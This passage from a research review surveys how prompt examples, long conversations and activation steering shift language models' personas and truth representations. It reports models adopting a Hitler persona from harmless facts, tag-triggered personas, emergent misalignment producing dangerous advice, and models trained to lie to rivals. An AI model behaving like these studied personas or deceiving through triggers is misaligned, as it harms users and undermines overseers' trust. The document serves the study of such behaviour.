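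In general, the layer at which a model settles on an answer is not enough on its own to tell reliably whether that answer is wrong. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) compared this layer for right and wrong answers in five models. The models tended to settle on wrong answers later in 97% of the comparisons, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3.

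## How examples and conversation shift the model's character

Wrong labels and banned words change single answers, but other material in a prompt can change the model's whole persona, including who it says it is, what opinions it gives and how careful its advice is. The log-odds arithmetic that the selection view applies to tasks can also describe this change.

### The odds of a persona

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat examples and steering as two ways to change one quantity, the odds that the model answers in a given persona. They start from Bayes' rule, written in logarithms:

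log odds after the examples = log odds before them + log [p(examples | persona) / p(examples | no persona)]

If every example fits the persona and counts equally, the last term grows in proportion to N, the number of examples. In practice, each additional example changes a model's predictions less than the one before, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply the term by N^(−α), which turns γN into γN^(1−α).

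For steering, they assume that the log odds of a persona rise steadily as a state moves along one direction. Adding the steering vector with strength m then adds a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. The full formula is

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- b is the log odds with no examples and no steering. It is negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts.
- a is the amount that one unit of steering adds, and a negative m steers away from the persona.
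- γ is the amount that the first example adds.
- α sets how quickly later examples lose weight. At α = 0, they all count equally.

The probability of the persona is 1 / (1 + exp(−log odds)). It passes 50% when the log odds are zero, which means γN^(1−α) = −(a·m + b). Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In an invented case with b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the examples contribute the square root of N.

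| Examples | Log odds, no steering | Probability, no steering | Probability when steering adds 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The first example adds 1 to the log odds, and the sixteenth adds only 0.13. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds moves the crossover from 16 examples to 9, and steering that subtracts 1 moves it to 25. A persona with b = −8 would need 64 examples to reach the crossover, four times as many as one with b = −4.

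Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five personas that the model rarely adopts: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fit the persona. Since the only possible answers were yes and no, they could read the persona's probability from two logits.

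The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the model's average behaviour at some steering strengths, then used the formula to predict its behaviour at the others. The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at r = 0.98, and the predicted crossover points correlated with the actual ones at r = 0.97. The formula also worked on a task without a persona, where the model labelled the sentiment of financial news using labels with swapped meanings. It therefore seems to describe how evidence in a prompt adds up in general, not just evidence about character.

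The correlations are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the steering strengths left out of each fit lay between strengths included in it, and a formula with four adjustable constants can fit many S-shaped curves. Bigelow and colleagues also chose personas that they expected the model to pick up within 128 examples. Their models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, every question had a yes-or-no answer, and the formula fits averages better than individual responses. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

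Agreeing with a psychopathic statement on a questionnaire is also much less than behaving like a psychopath. Testing whether a persona spreads to other behaviour requires asking the model open-ended questions on unrelated subjects.

### Harmless facts about Hitler

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Berczi, Kim and colleagues described giving Llama 3.3 70B a prompt of short questions and first-person answers based on Adolf Hitler's life, such as "I was born in Austria near the German border." Other answers covered details like his favourite music and daily habits. Each answer was harmless, and none was enough on its own to identify him.

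They then asked the model either about its identity, such as its name and its mother's name, or about something unrelated, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the other answers from 0 to 100 for alignment.

With about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time, and with 15 it did so almost always. The log-odds formula fitted this curve well. The alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53, but the post also gives a score of 20–30 with 32 facts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler up to about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. A model can therefore identify as a character most of the time while adopting much less of the character's outlook.

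The five questions probably exaggerate how far the change spreads. They cover topics such as power, gender roles and historical dinner guests, where an imitation of Hitler would be hard to miss. On a wider set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell from about 91 to 74, partly because the persona had little effect on answers to many questions about AI and society.

None of the facts mentioned Hitler's values, so the model must have supplied those from its training. This fits the selection view. Berczi and colleagues also tried lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names from an earlier study of fine-tuning, and found essentially no change in persona with up to 90 examples. They suggest that such lists don't point to any well-known character, which also fits the selection view.

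The effect varied across other characters. Prompts based on US presidents led to president-related answers 40–60% of the time with 32 examples. For the villainous Terminator of the first film, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers about 44% of the time after one example, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32. But GPT-4.1 was more resistant than Llama to the Hitler persona, so which model is more susceptible depends on the character. The formula would need a different b for each pair of model and persona.

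Berczi and colleagues also made the persona depend on whether the question had tags. They mixed equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary assistant answers, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace", and put tags around only the Hitler facts. The model identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time when the new question had the tags, and stayed closer to the normal assistant when it didn't. When they tagged the assistant answers instead, the pattern reversed. A single value for the log odds can't describe this behaviour, because the same examples affect the model differently depending on whether the question is tagged. A developer who tested only untagged questions could miss the persona.

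Ordinary assistant answers also served as evidence against the persona. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then tried to reverse the effect by placing assistant answers in the prompt. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. Berczi and colleagues explain the drop by adding to the log odds a term for fine-tuning that the evidence in the prompt has to outweigh.

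Two results don't fit simple addition. In the versions fine-tuned for one and two passes, the first four to eight assistant answers made the model more likely to identify as Hitler. Berczi and colleagues think this happened because the question-and-answer format resembled the training data. In a model fine-tuned to show the persona only with tags, untagged assistant answers raised its rate of identifying as Hitler on tagged questions from 60% to 72%. The researchers think this model keeps separate odds for tagged and untagged text. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results.

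### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that follows from narrow harmful training data or examples. Researchers first found it in fine-tuned models. For instance, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code might later give dangerous medical advice or express contempt for humanity, although its fine-tuning data contained nothing similar.

A common explanation is that the narrow data change the model's persona. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes one version of this explanation, called the persona selection model. In this version, an assistant that secretly inserts security flaws is probably malicious in general, so training on such code makes a malicious persona more likely. The paper notes that this doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues report supporting evidence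 in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). In four open models, fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to the assistant's identity.

A trained behaviour can spread to other subjects to varying degrees. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, then compared how often they gave unsafe advice about that subject and about others, such as home repairs. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the two rates lay close to a straight line, and the models mostly shared the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mainly moved a model along this line, so a model that gave less unsafe advice about other subjects usually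 gave less about the trained subject too.

Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, tested whether examples in a prompt can have the same effect without any training. They gave each of 11 models 16 examples of bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, followed by an open-ended question on another subject. In a second experiment with nine of the models, the examples were common false beliefs, such as that bulls hate the colour red. GPT-4o scored the answers, and those with less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence counted as misaligned.

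| Model | Misaligned after bad advice | Misaligned after false beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0% | 0% |

Without examples, these models gave only one misaligned answer, from Gemini 3 Pro, about keeping a neighbour off a lawn. The true rates may be somewhat higher than those in the table. Two of the researchers checked 136 answers themselves and found that GPT-4o had missed more than a third of those they considered misaligned and had wrongly flagged at most one.

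The rate of misaligned answers rose as Afonin and colleagues increased the number of false beliefs from 2 to 32, and it rose more steeply in Gemini 3 Pro than in Kimi K2 Thinking. Gemini gave some misaligned answers after only two false beliefs. Larger models had clearly higher rates than smaller ones in five of nine comparisons and a clearly lower rate in one. Turning on written reasoning did not lower the rate.

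Mixing true answers into the examples lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 24.2% when all the examples were false to 7.9% when three quarters were false and 1.6% when half were. This is roughly what we would expect from the log-odds account if true answers count as evidence for the normal assistant.

The kind of falsehood also mattered. Conspiracy theories led Gemini 3 Pro to give misaligned answers 33% of the time, while logical falsehoods, such as "not all real numbers are real numbers", did so 3% of the time. This may be because conspiracy theories, unlike logical falsehoods, are typical of a certain kind of speaker. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after logical falsehoods and 0% of the time after bad advice.

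Examples of insecure code, the classic trigger in fine-tuning, had no such effect in the four models tested. Qwen3 Max sometimes just continued the format. For instance, it answered a request for hangover help with Python code.

Afonin and colleagues also read the reasoning that models wrote before misaligned answers. In 67% of 264 cases, it contained words such as "harm", "dangerous" or "reckless". One question came from a beginner who planned to go scuba diving without taking a course. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro described a conflict between continuing the pattern of incorrect answers and giving safe advice, then answered that nothing bad would happen. In another run on the same question, it decided to put safety first and listed the ways the dive could kill the user. So the model could still recognise danger after seeing the examples.

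### Long conversations and long documents

A model's answers can also shift when nobody has chosen examples to change them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their view on a question, gave them a long task, and then asked again. They also measured actions by giving the models a choice of tools that implied one view or the other. The questions were about moral dilemmas and possibly unsafe requests when the task was debate or persuasion, and about politics when it was reading or research. The table shows how often the view or the action changed.

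| Task | GPT-5: view | GPT-5: action | Claude 4 Sonnet: view | Claude 4 Sonnet: action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate with another model | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Another model persuades it with facts | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading long political texts | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Doing its own research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

The stated views changed mostly in the first few rounds of a conversation, while the actions kept changing as it went on. Views and actions often changed by different amounts, so a model's stated opinion is an imperfect guide to what it will do.

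A changed answer is not always worse. In the unsafe-request questions, one model was willing to help and the other refused. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often persuaded its partner that a request might be harmful, so some changes made the partner more cautious. A model should also sometimes change its view when it hears a good argument.

The reading results are more worrying because the models weren't told to change their answers. But the changes partly cancelled out. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its political answers after reading, yet conservative texts increased its share of conservative answers by only 7.2 percentage points, and progressive texts reduced it by 1.4. To test whether particular arguments were responsible, Geng and colleagues hid up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. In a smaller test on selected conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its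 answers with the full text and 83–90% with the sentences hidden. A text's general outlook may therefore matter more than its arguments about the question, though the method could have missed relevant sentences that used different words.

Conversation can also shift how a model talks about itself. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds of conversation with itself. The subject seems to matter, since *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found the largest internal drift in therapy-like and philosophical conversations.

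In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in the model's character across 57 real coding sessions, some with thousands of steps. They copied a session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question, and compared the answer with one given after meaningless text of the same length. After a real session, a model that would normally say it has no preferences might name Python as its favourite programming language. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models became less like the standard assistant by at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale.

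The change was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly, although the word "drift" suggests a slow build-up. Text from unrelated coding sessions caused a similar change, so the details of the conversation were not responsible. The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average change of 0.165 points in Claude Sonnet 5, but judges from different model families disagreed even about its direction. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.2 points, GPT-6 hardly changed, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

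Naming a favourite language is harmless, and Ding and colleagues do not claim that the models' underlying character changed. In the main comparison, all 23 models also read a session written by Claude, so some may simply have copied its style.

### Models that influence each other

When several models work together, each one's output becomes part of the others' prompts. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) studied this in more than 3,500 three-player games in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*. In each of five rounds, the players talked and then chose whether to cooperate. Before and after each game, they answered yes-or-no questions about their traits, taken from the same collection that Bigelow and colleagues used.

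Chang and colleagues tracked a player whose system prompt told it only to be a competitive game player and follow the rules. Either the other two players had the same prompt, or one was benevolent and the other malicious. The table gives the change in the tracked player's trait scores, in percentage points.

| Model | Psychopathy: same prompts | Psychopathy: mixed prompts | Agreeableness: same prompts | Agreeableness: mixed prompts |
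| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +17 | +35 | −17 | −32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +9 | +16 | −9 | −15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −1 | +1 | +4 | +3 |

Llama and DeepSeek became more antisocial even when no player had malicious instructions, so the game itself caused part of the change. The additional change in mixed games is better evidence that one model's behaviour affects another's. The other two models mostly did not become more antisocial, and some of Qwen's antisocial scores fell.

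Repeating the system prompt during the game often worsened the shift in the model's character. In mixed games, Llama's psychopathy score rose by 46 points when the prompt was repeated. Chang and colleagues argue that this happens because the prompt leaves out traits the model had by default, such as agreeableness. A simpler explanation is that the prompt described the model as a competitive player, so repeating it made the model more competitive. Adding statements of the model's original good traits limited the rise to 1 point. However, those statements came from the questionnaire used to measure the traits, so part of the improvement may not extend beyond it.

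Less competitive settings may produce less drift. In the simulated conversations of *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), only 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B moved away from their early values, on the stricter of two measures. This measure compares a character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, so it may understate later changes. According to the study, interactions can also distort the overall mix of values in a simulated population even when few characters change.

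### Whether the model is inferring what the user wants

Another possible explanation for many of these results is that the model infers from the prompt that the user wants a different kind of answer and provides it, without any change of character. For example, a list of false answers followed by a new question looks like a request for another false answer.

The reasoning in the scuba-diving example fits this reading, because the model identified the danger but treated the pattern as something it was supposed to continue. Afonin and colleagues propose that training teaches models both to be safe and to follow the context, and that bad examples make these aims conflict. They tested this by adding an instruction to put safety first. The rate of misaligned answers after examples of false beliefs fell from 24.2% to 1.2% in Gemini 3 Pro, from 7.7% to 4.1% in Grok 4, and to zero in Kimi K2 Thinking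 and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking. An instruction to put the context first raised the rate in every model except Grok 4.

A truly malicious character would have little reason to obey a request to be safe, so the large drops favour the rival reading. They aren't conclusive, though. A request for safety is also evidence that the conversation calls for the ordinary assistant, so we would expect a drop under the persona account too.

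Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, kept a set of harmful answers the same and changed only how the prompt presented them. A Gemini 3.1 model gave misaligned answers to about 30% of the test questions when the harmful answers appeared as the assistant's own earlier behaviour, but to less than 1% when they appeared as excerpts from documents. Safe text had no harmful effect, even with an instruction to continue in the same manner.

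Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would produce this pattern. Inference about the persona would also produce it, because a model's earlier answers are good evidence of its character and a quoted document is not. The comparison rules out a simple effect of exposure but doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

Their other results limit how far either explanation applies. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between the two presentations. In Gemini, the effect of the financial examples was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened with more, because the model refused more often. The log-odds formula can't produce this decline, since under it each matching example should raise the odds. Instructing the model in a system message to treat the text as untrusted evidence also reduced misaligned answers to zero in all four tests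 that used this instruction.

The formula doesn't distinguish between the two readings either. The same examples would make both "the speaker is this character" and "the user wants this character" more probable, and the two probabilities could follow the same curve. In early follow-up work, Berczi and colleagues found some responses in which the model treated the character as an imitation and others in which it apparently did not. Behaviour alone may not separate these cases, which is one reason *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to models given the same kind of biographical facts.

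## Whether playing a role changes what the model represents as true

Researchers have used truth probes to check whether a model that answers as Hitler or Aristotle also changes what it represents as true. Two studies from 2026 seem to reach conflicting results. Lampinen, Li and colleagues found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a conversation can flip which answers a model represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that models playing historical characters assert outdated claims but still mostly represent them as false.

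### A truth probe on opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and trained a probe on the model's internal state at the answer token to separate right answers from wrong ones. This method also shows how the model represents answers it would never give on its own.

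If φ is the probe's score, the main measure is

margin = Σ [φ(question, right answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

Suppose the right answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, both answers look false, but the question still adds 5 because the difference between the scores is unchanged. If the right answer instead drops to −1 and the wrong one rises to 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin therefore means that wrong answers score higher than right ones overall.

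The researchers first gave Gemma a short exchange in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The assistant then gives two such answers, including that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. After this exchange, the margin for other science questions was negative, and a similar probe for ethics flipped too. Gemma also followed the user's request in its answers, so its accuracy fell from 99% to 12%.

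Gemma probably still represented the facts correctly. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned to detect the answer the user expects, which in ordinary prompts is also the true answer. They therefore retrained it on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, always labelled by the real facts, and used the new probe in the rest of their experiments.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the problem in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the answer the model should give differ only in conversations with rivals, so a truth probe trained only on conversations with allies could be reading either one.

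Jayabahu tested this on three versions of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival. The score was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Still, its success shows that the model's states can contain the true answer even when a probe trained only on allies reads it backwards.

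### Conversations that flip the reading

Lampinen and colleagues used the retrained probe to test two longer conversations. In one, taken from an earlier publication, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers presented the model's lines as Gemma's own earlier replies.

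On questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), the margin started positive and became negative. On general facts it stayed roughly the same. Gemma's accuracy followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
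| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret, because people disagree about the right answers to questions about machine consciousness. The margin also flipped in a repeat of the consciousness conversation where Gemma wrote its own replies, so the effect doesn't depend on another model's words.

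The changes were easy to reverse. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. The researchers also extended the chakras conversation with one more exchange, in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. This moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's representations follow the role it is playing and that its underlying knowledge probably hasn't changed.

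Fiction had much less effect. When Gemma's context included a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, presented as Gemma's own reply to a request for a story, the margin barely changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed it somewhat more, but still far less than the conversation about consciousness did. The stories and conversations differ in content as well as framing, so this comparison can't fully isolate the effect of playing a role.

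The flip was already present at around layers 24 to 26 of Gemma's 62, the first layers where the probe could read truth reliably, and it persisted through the later layers. When GPT-J was given false labels, its middle layers favoured the right answer, and later layers then lowered that answer's score. Lampinen and colleagues found no such stage in Gemma, but there could be one in the earlier layers, where their probe didn't work.

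The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a weaker version of the effect, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. This may be because the smallest model is worse at using a long context. Only the opposite-day result was replicated in another model family, with Qwen3 14B. Without any conversation, that model answered just 52% of the consciousness questions correctly, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a flip.

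The effect of steering also depended on the context. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations, at the token before the answer, that predicts whether the model will say "Yes". Without a conversation, pushing the activations along this direction made Gemma say "Yes" to chakra questions more often. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it say "Yes" less often. For questions about consciousness, the push had similar effects with and without the conversation. This direction is different from the one the truth probe uses, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the flipped truth representations cause the model's answers.

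### Historical characters with outdated beliefs

Sturgeon and his co-authors used Llama 3.3 70B and 15 characters: ten real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed (for example, that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves) and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Since all the statements are false, a difference between the two groups should reflect the character's beliefs and not the facts.

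They trained their probe on 1,600 plain factual statements, half of them true. They then assigned the model each character using either a detailed system prompt or up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life. Berczi and colleagues had used the question-and-answer method for Hitler. The table shows how the average truth score changed at layer 30.

| Statements | With a system prompt | With 32 biographical facts |
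| --- | --- | --- |
| False, but the character would believe them | −0.91 | −0.50 |
| False, and the character would reject them | −1.88 | −1.38 |
| True, and the character would accept them | −1.61 | −1.84 |
| True, but about the modern world | −1.73 | −1.32 |

All the scores fell, so the prompts did not make the character's false beliefs look truer in absolute terms. The scores for those beliefs fell the least, and with the system prompt they fell by 0.97 less than the scores for other falsehoods. At layer 56, this difference was 0.86 with the system prompt and 0.46 with the biographical facts, and it was positive for all 15 characters.

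These raw numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how far apart true and false statements usually score. For Qwen 3 8B, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* gives the difference on a calibrated scale, where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The difference was only about 0.03 with either kind of prompt.

Much of the selective shift in Llama also depended little on the particular character. At layer 30, a character's own biographical facts produced a difference of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for facts about the other characters and about 0.35 for encyclopedia-style facts. A general impression of the past may be enough to make outdated claims seem somewhat less false. In Qwen 3 8B, however, only the character's own facts had a positive effect.

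If the model had adopted the character's worldview, we would also expect it to represent some modern truths as false, such as germ theory for a character who lived before it was accepted. Neither kind of prompt significantly lowered the scores of such truths compared with truths the character would have accepted.

The biographical method often failed to make the model adopt the character. With 32 facts, Llama identified as the right character only 50% of the time on average, and it never did so for some of the more obscure characters. The small shift with biographical facts is therefore an average that includes these failures. The system prompt produced the right identity every time.

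### Defending a claim and reasoning from it

The researchers also changed the model's weights in three ways and measured the results on the calibrated scale. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in a character's voice raised the score of that character's false beliefs by 0.05. Open Character Training, a longer process that starts from a written description of a character's voice and outlook, raised it by 0.12. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment, raised the score of some false statements by 0.28.

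The figures of 0.05 and 0.28 are for different statements, though. The larger one is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them. Across all 13 categories tested on the misaligned model, the average increase was 0.11, and for plain factual errors it was 0.01. Emergent misalignment changed the truth scores more broadly than ordinary persona training, but comparing 0.05 with 0.28 exaggerates the difference.

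The researchers ran two behavioural tests on the same trained models. In the challenge test, they inserted a false claim as the model's own earlier reply and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the reasoning test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. For instance, a model that accepts that the aether exists should use it when explaining how light crosses empty space.

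| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Change in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

When challenged, the persona-tuned models defended 65% of the true statements that their character would have accepted, but only 0.5% of the falsehoods that the character would have rejected, so they weren't just giving in to every challenge. They often withdrew a claim while staying in character, so a model could give up Darwin's mistake and still speak as Darwin.

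The amount of training doesn't explain the difference either. After training on 7,049 examples each, a character defended 3% of its false claims and a misaligned model defended 46%.

The misaligned model's persistence in false claims is harder to interpret. It defended them and reasoned from them at high rates in every category, including plain factual errors whose truth scores had hardly changed. Across categories, the rate of defence did not correlate significantly with the change in truth score. The training may have made the model more likely to stand by anything it appeared to have said, in addition to changing what it represents as true.

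In the persona-tuned models, individual statements with higher truth scores were also more likely to be defended when challenged. Among 1,800 statements that the characters would have believed, the models defended about 7% of those scoring one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it. The average correlation was 0.21, so the scores account for only about 4% of the variation. Part of the link could arise because some falsehoods are more plausible than others. Using the change in each statement's score during training partly removes this problem, and gave a correlation of 0.15.

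This analysis used layer 30, where the probe works poorly on text in chat format. The researchers had trained the probe on plain text, and when they put ordinary true and false statements into Llama's chat template, its accuracy dropped to chance at layers 24 to 30. At layer 56 it reached an AUROC of 0.92. A noisy probe could hide a stronger link between truth scores and behaviour, but it also makes the reported link hard to interpret. In the misaligned model, the correlation within categories was about zero.

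### Why the two studies differ

| | Lampinen and colleagues | *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the questions or statements are about | The subject of the conversation | Mistaken beliefs from the character's era |
| What the prompt contains | Claims about that subject | A character description or biographical facts |
| Where the tested claim is | The model's reply | The user's message |
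| What the probe learned from | Questions and answers, including on opposite day | Plain statements |
| What the main measure compares | Right and wrong answers to the same question | Two kinds of false statement |

The most important difference is probably the content of the prompts. In the chakras conversation, the model makes claims about the subject of the later questions, whereas a biography of Darwin needn't mention the aether. Lampinen and colleagues found that the margin for general facts persisted after the same conversation. In both studies, then, taking on a role did not change most of what the model represents as true.

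Earlier work also suggests that claims in the prompt affect what a model represents as true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed a related premise before each statement and applied truth probes to Llama 2 and OLMo models. A supporting premise raised the statement's score and a contradicting one lowered it, at every layer where the probe worked. In later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo was more likely than the base version to represent earlier assertions as true, even when this conflicted with its own assessment of them.

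In the same experiments, when Schouten and colleagues trained the probes without premises, unrelated or scrambled text often changed the scores about as much as a relevant premise did. A change in a truth score after a long conversation is therefore weak evidence on its own. The reversal in Gemma is more convincing because it was mostly limited to questions about the topic.

The length of the context probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The opposite-day exchange reversed the original probe's output in three short turns, while 32 biographical questions and answers had only a small effect.

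The position of the claim is harder to rule out. When the model's own reply contains a "Yes", the model has just asserted it in its role, but it hasn't asserted a statement in the user's message. Sturgeon and his co-authors report that moving the statement to the model's turn doesn't significantly change their results. However, the appendix they cite for this instead covers whether a probe stays stable when fine-tuning changes the model.

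Differences in measurement may also make the results look further apart than they are. With 32 biographical facts, the scores of truths that the character would have accepted fell by 1.84 and the scores of the character's false beliefs fell by 0.50. The difference between true and false statements therefore shrank by 1.34, and with the system prompt it shrank by 0.70. On the margin used by Lampinen and colleagues, this would be a move toward a flip. These averages come from layer 30 and the statements aren't matched pairs, so they can't show whether any pair changed order. They do show that a prompt can lower the scores of false beliefs and still bring them closer to the scores of truths.

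### Whether a truth probe works in a new context

A fixed probe measures a state along one direction, but context can change the direction in which true and false answers differ. Let v be the state for the right answer minus the state for the wrong one, and w the probe's weights. The question then contributes

w · v = ‖w‖ ‖v‖ cos θ

to the margin, where θ is the angle between w and v. If v keeps its length and rotates from 0° to 60° away from w, the contribution halves. At 90° it is zero, and beyond that it is negative. The right and wrong answers may be just as easy to tell apart as before, but along a different direction.

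Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured such rotations in four models with 3 to 12 billion weights by comparing v for the same statement with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The two versions were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in direction in the middle layers, but they never aligned exactly. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated v more than passages that agreed with it. In three of the four models, this rotation increased again in the later layers. Context also usually made v longer, so it tended to separate true from false more widely.

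Retraining the probe for every context doesn't solve the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different system prompts telling it to deceive rivals. For one prompt, a probe retrained on that prompt's ally conversations scored 0.080 on rivals, while a probe trained on another prompt scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both had been perfectly accurate on allies. The first result alone might suggest that the prompt had reversed the model's representation of truth, but the scores differed only because the probes did.

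Lampinen and colleagues avoided this error by keeping the same probe throughout each conversation. But their training data don't separate the truth from what the speaker believes. The opposite-day examples only separate the truth from what the speaker says, because a speaker on opposite day says false things without believing them. A probe that tracks the speaker's beliefs would therefore pass every check on the training questions, but its output would flip when the character sincerely believes in chakras.

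Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile such results. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for several kinds of truth, including facts, logic, ethics and events in fiction. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But it scored only about 0.55, little better than chance, both on answers in which the model had deferred to a user's mistaken belief and on statements that followed the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world".

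A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. So some directions separate true from false in many contexts, while others work in only a few, and a probe trained in one context may find a mixture of both. The same probe can score a fictional claim, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", and an ordinary fact as true. This matters for role-play because a high score may mean only that a claim is true in the world under discussion.

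A direction that works across contexts isn't necessarily one that the model uses. When Ying and colleagues steered the model along a general truth direction, its preference for correct answers became slightly weaker, whereas directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened it. In Jayabahu's game, steering one of the lying Gemma models along the direction of the accurate probe produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. (A truth probe that works in many contexts could still be useful as a monitor.)

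### What "belief" can mean for a model in a role

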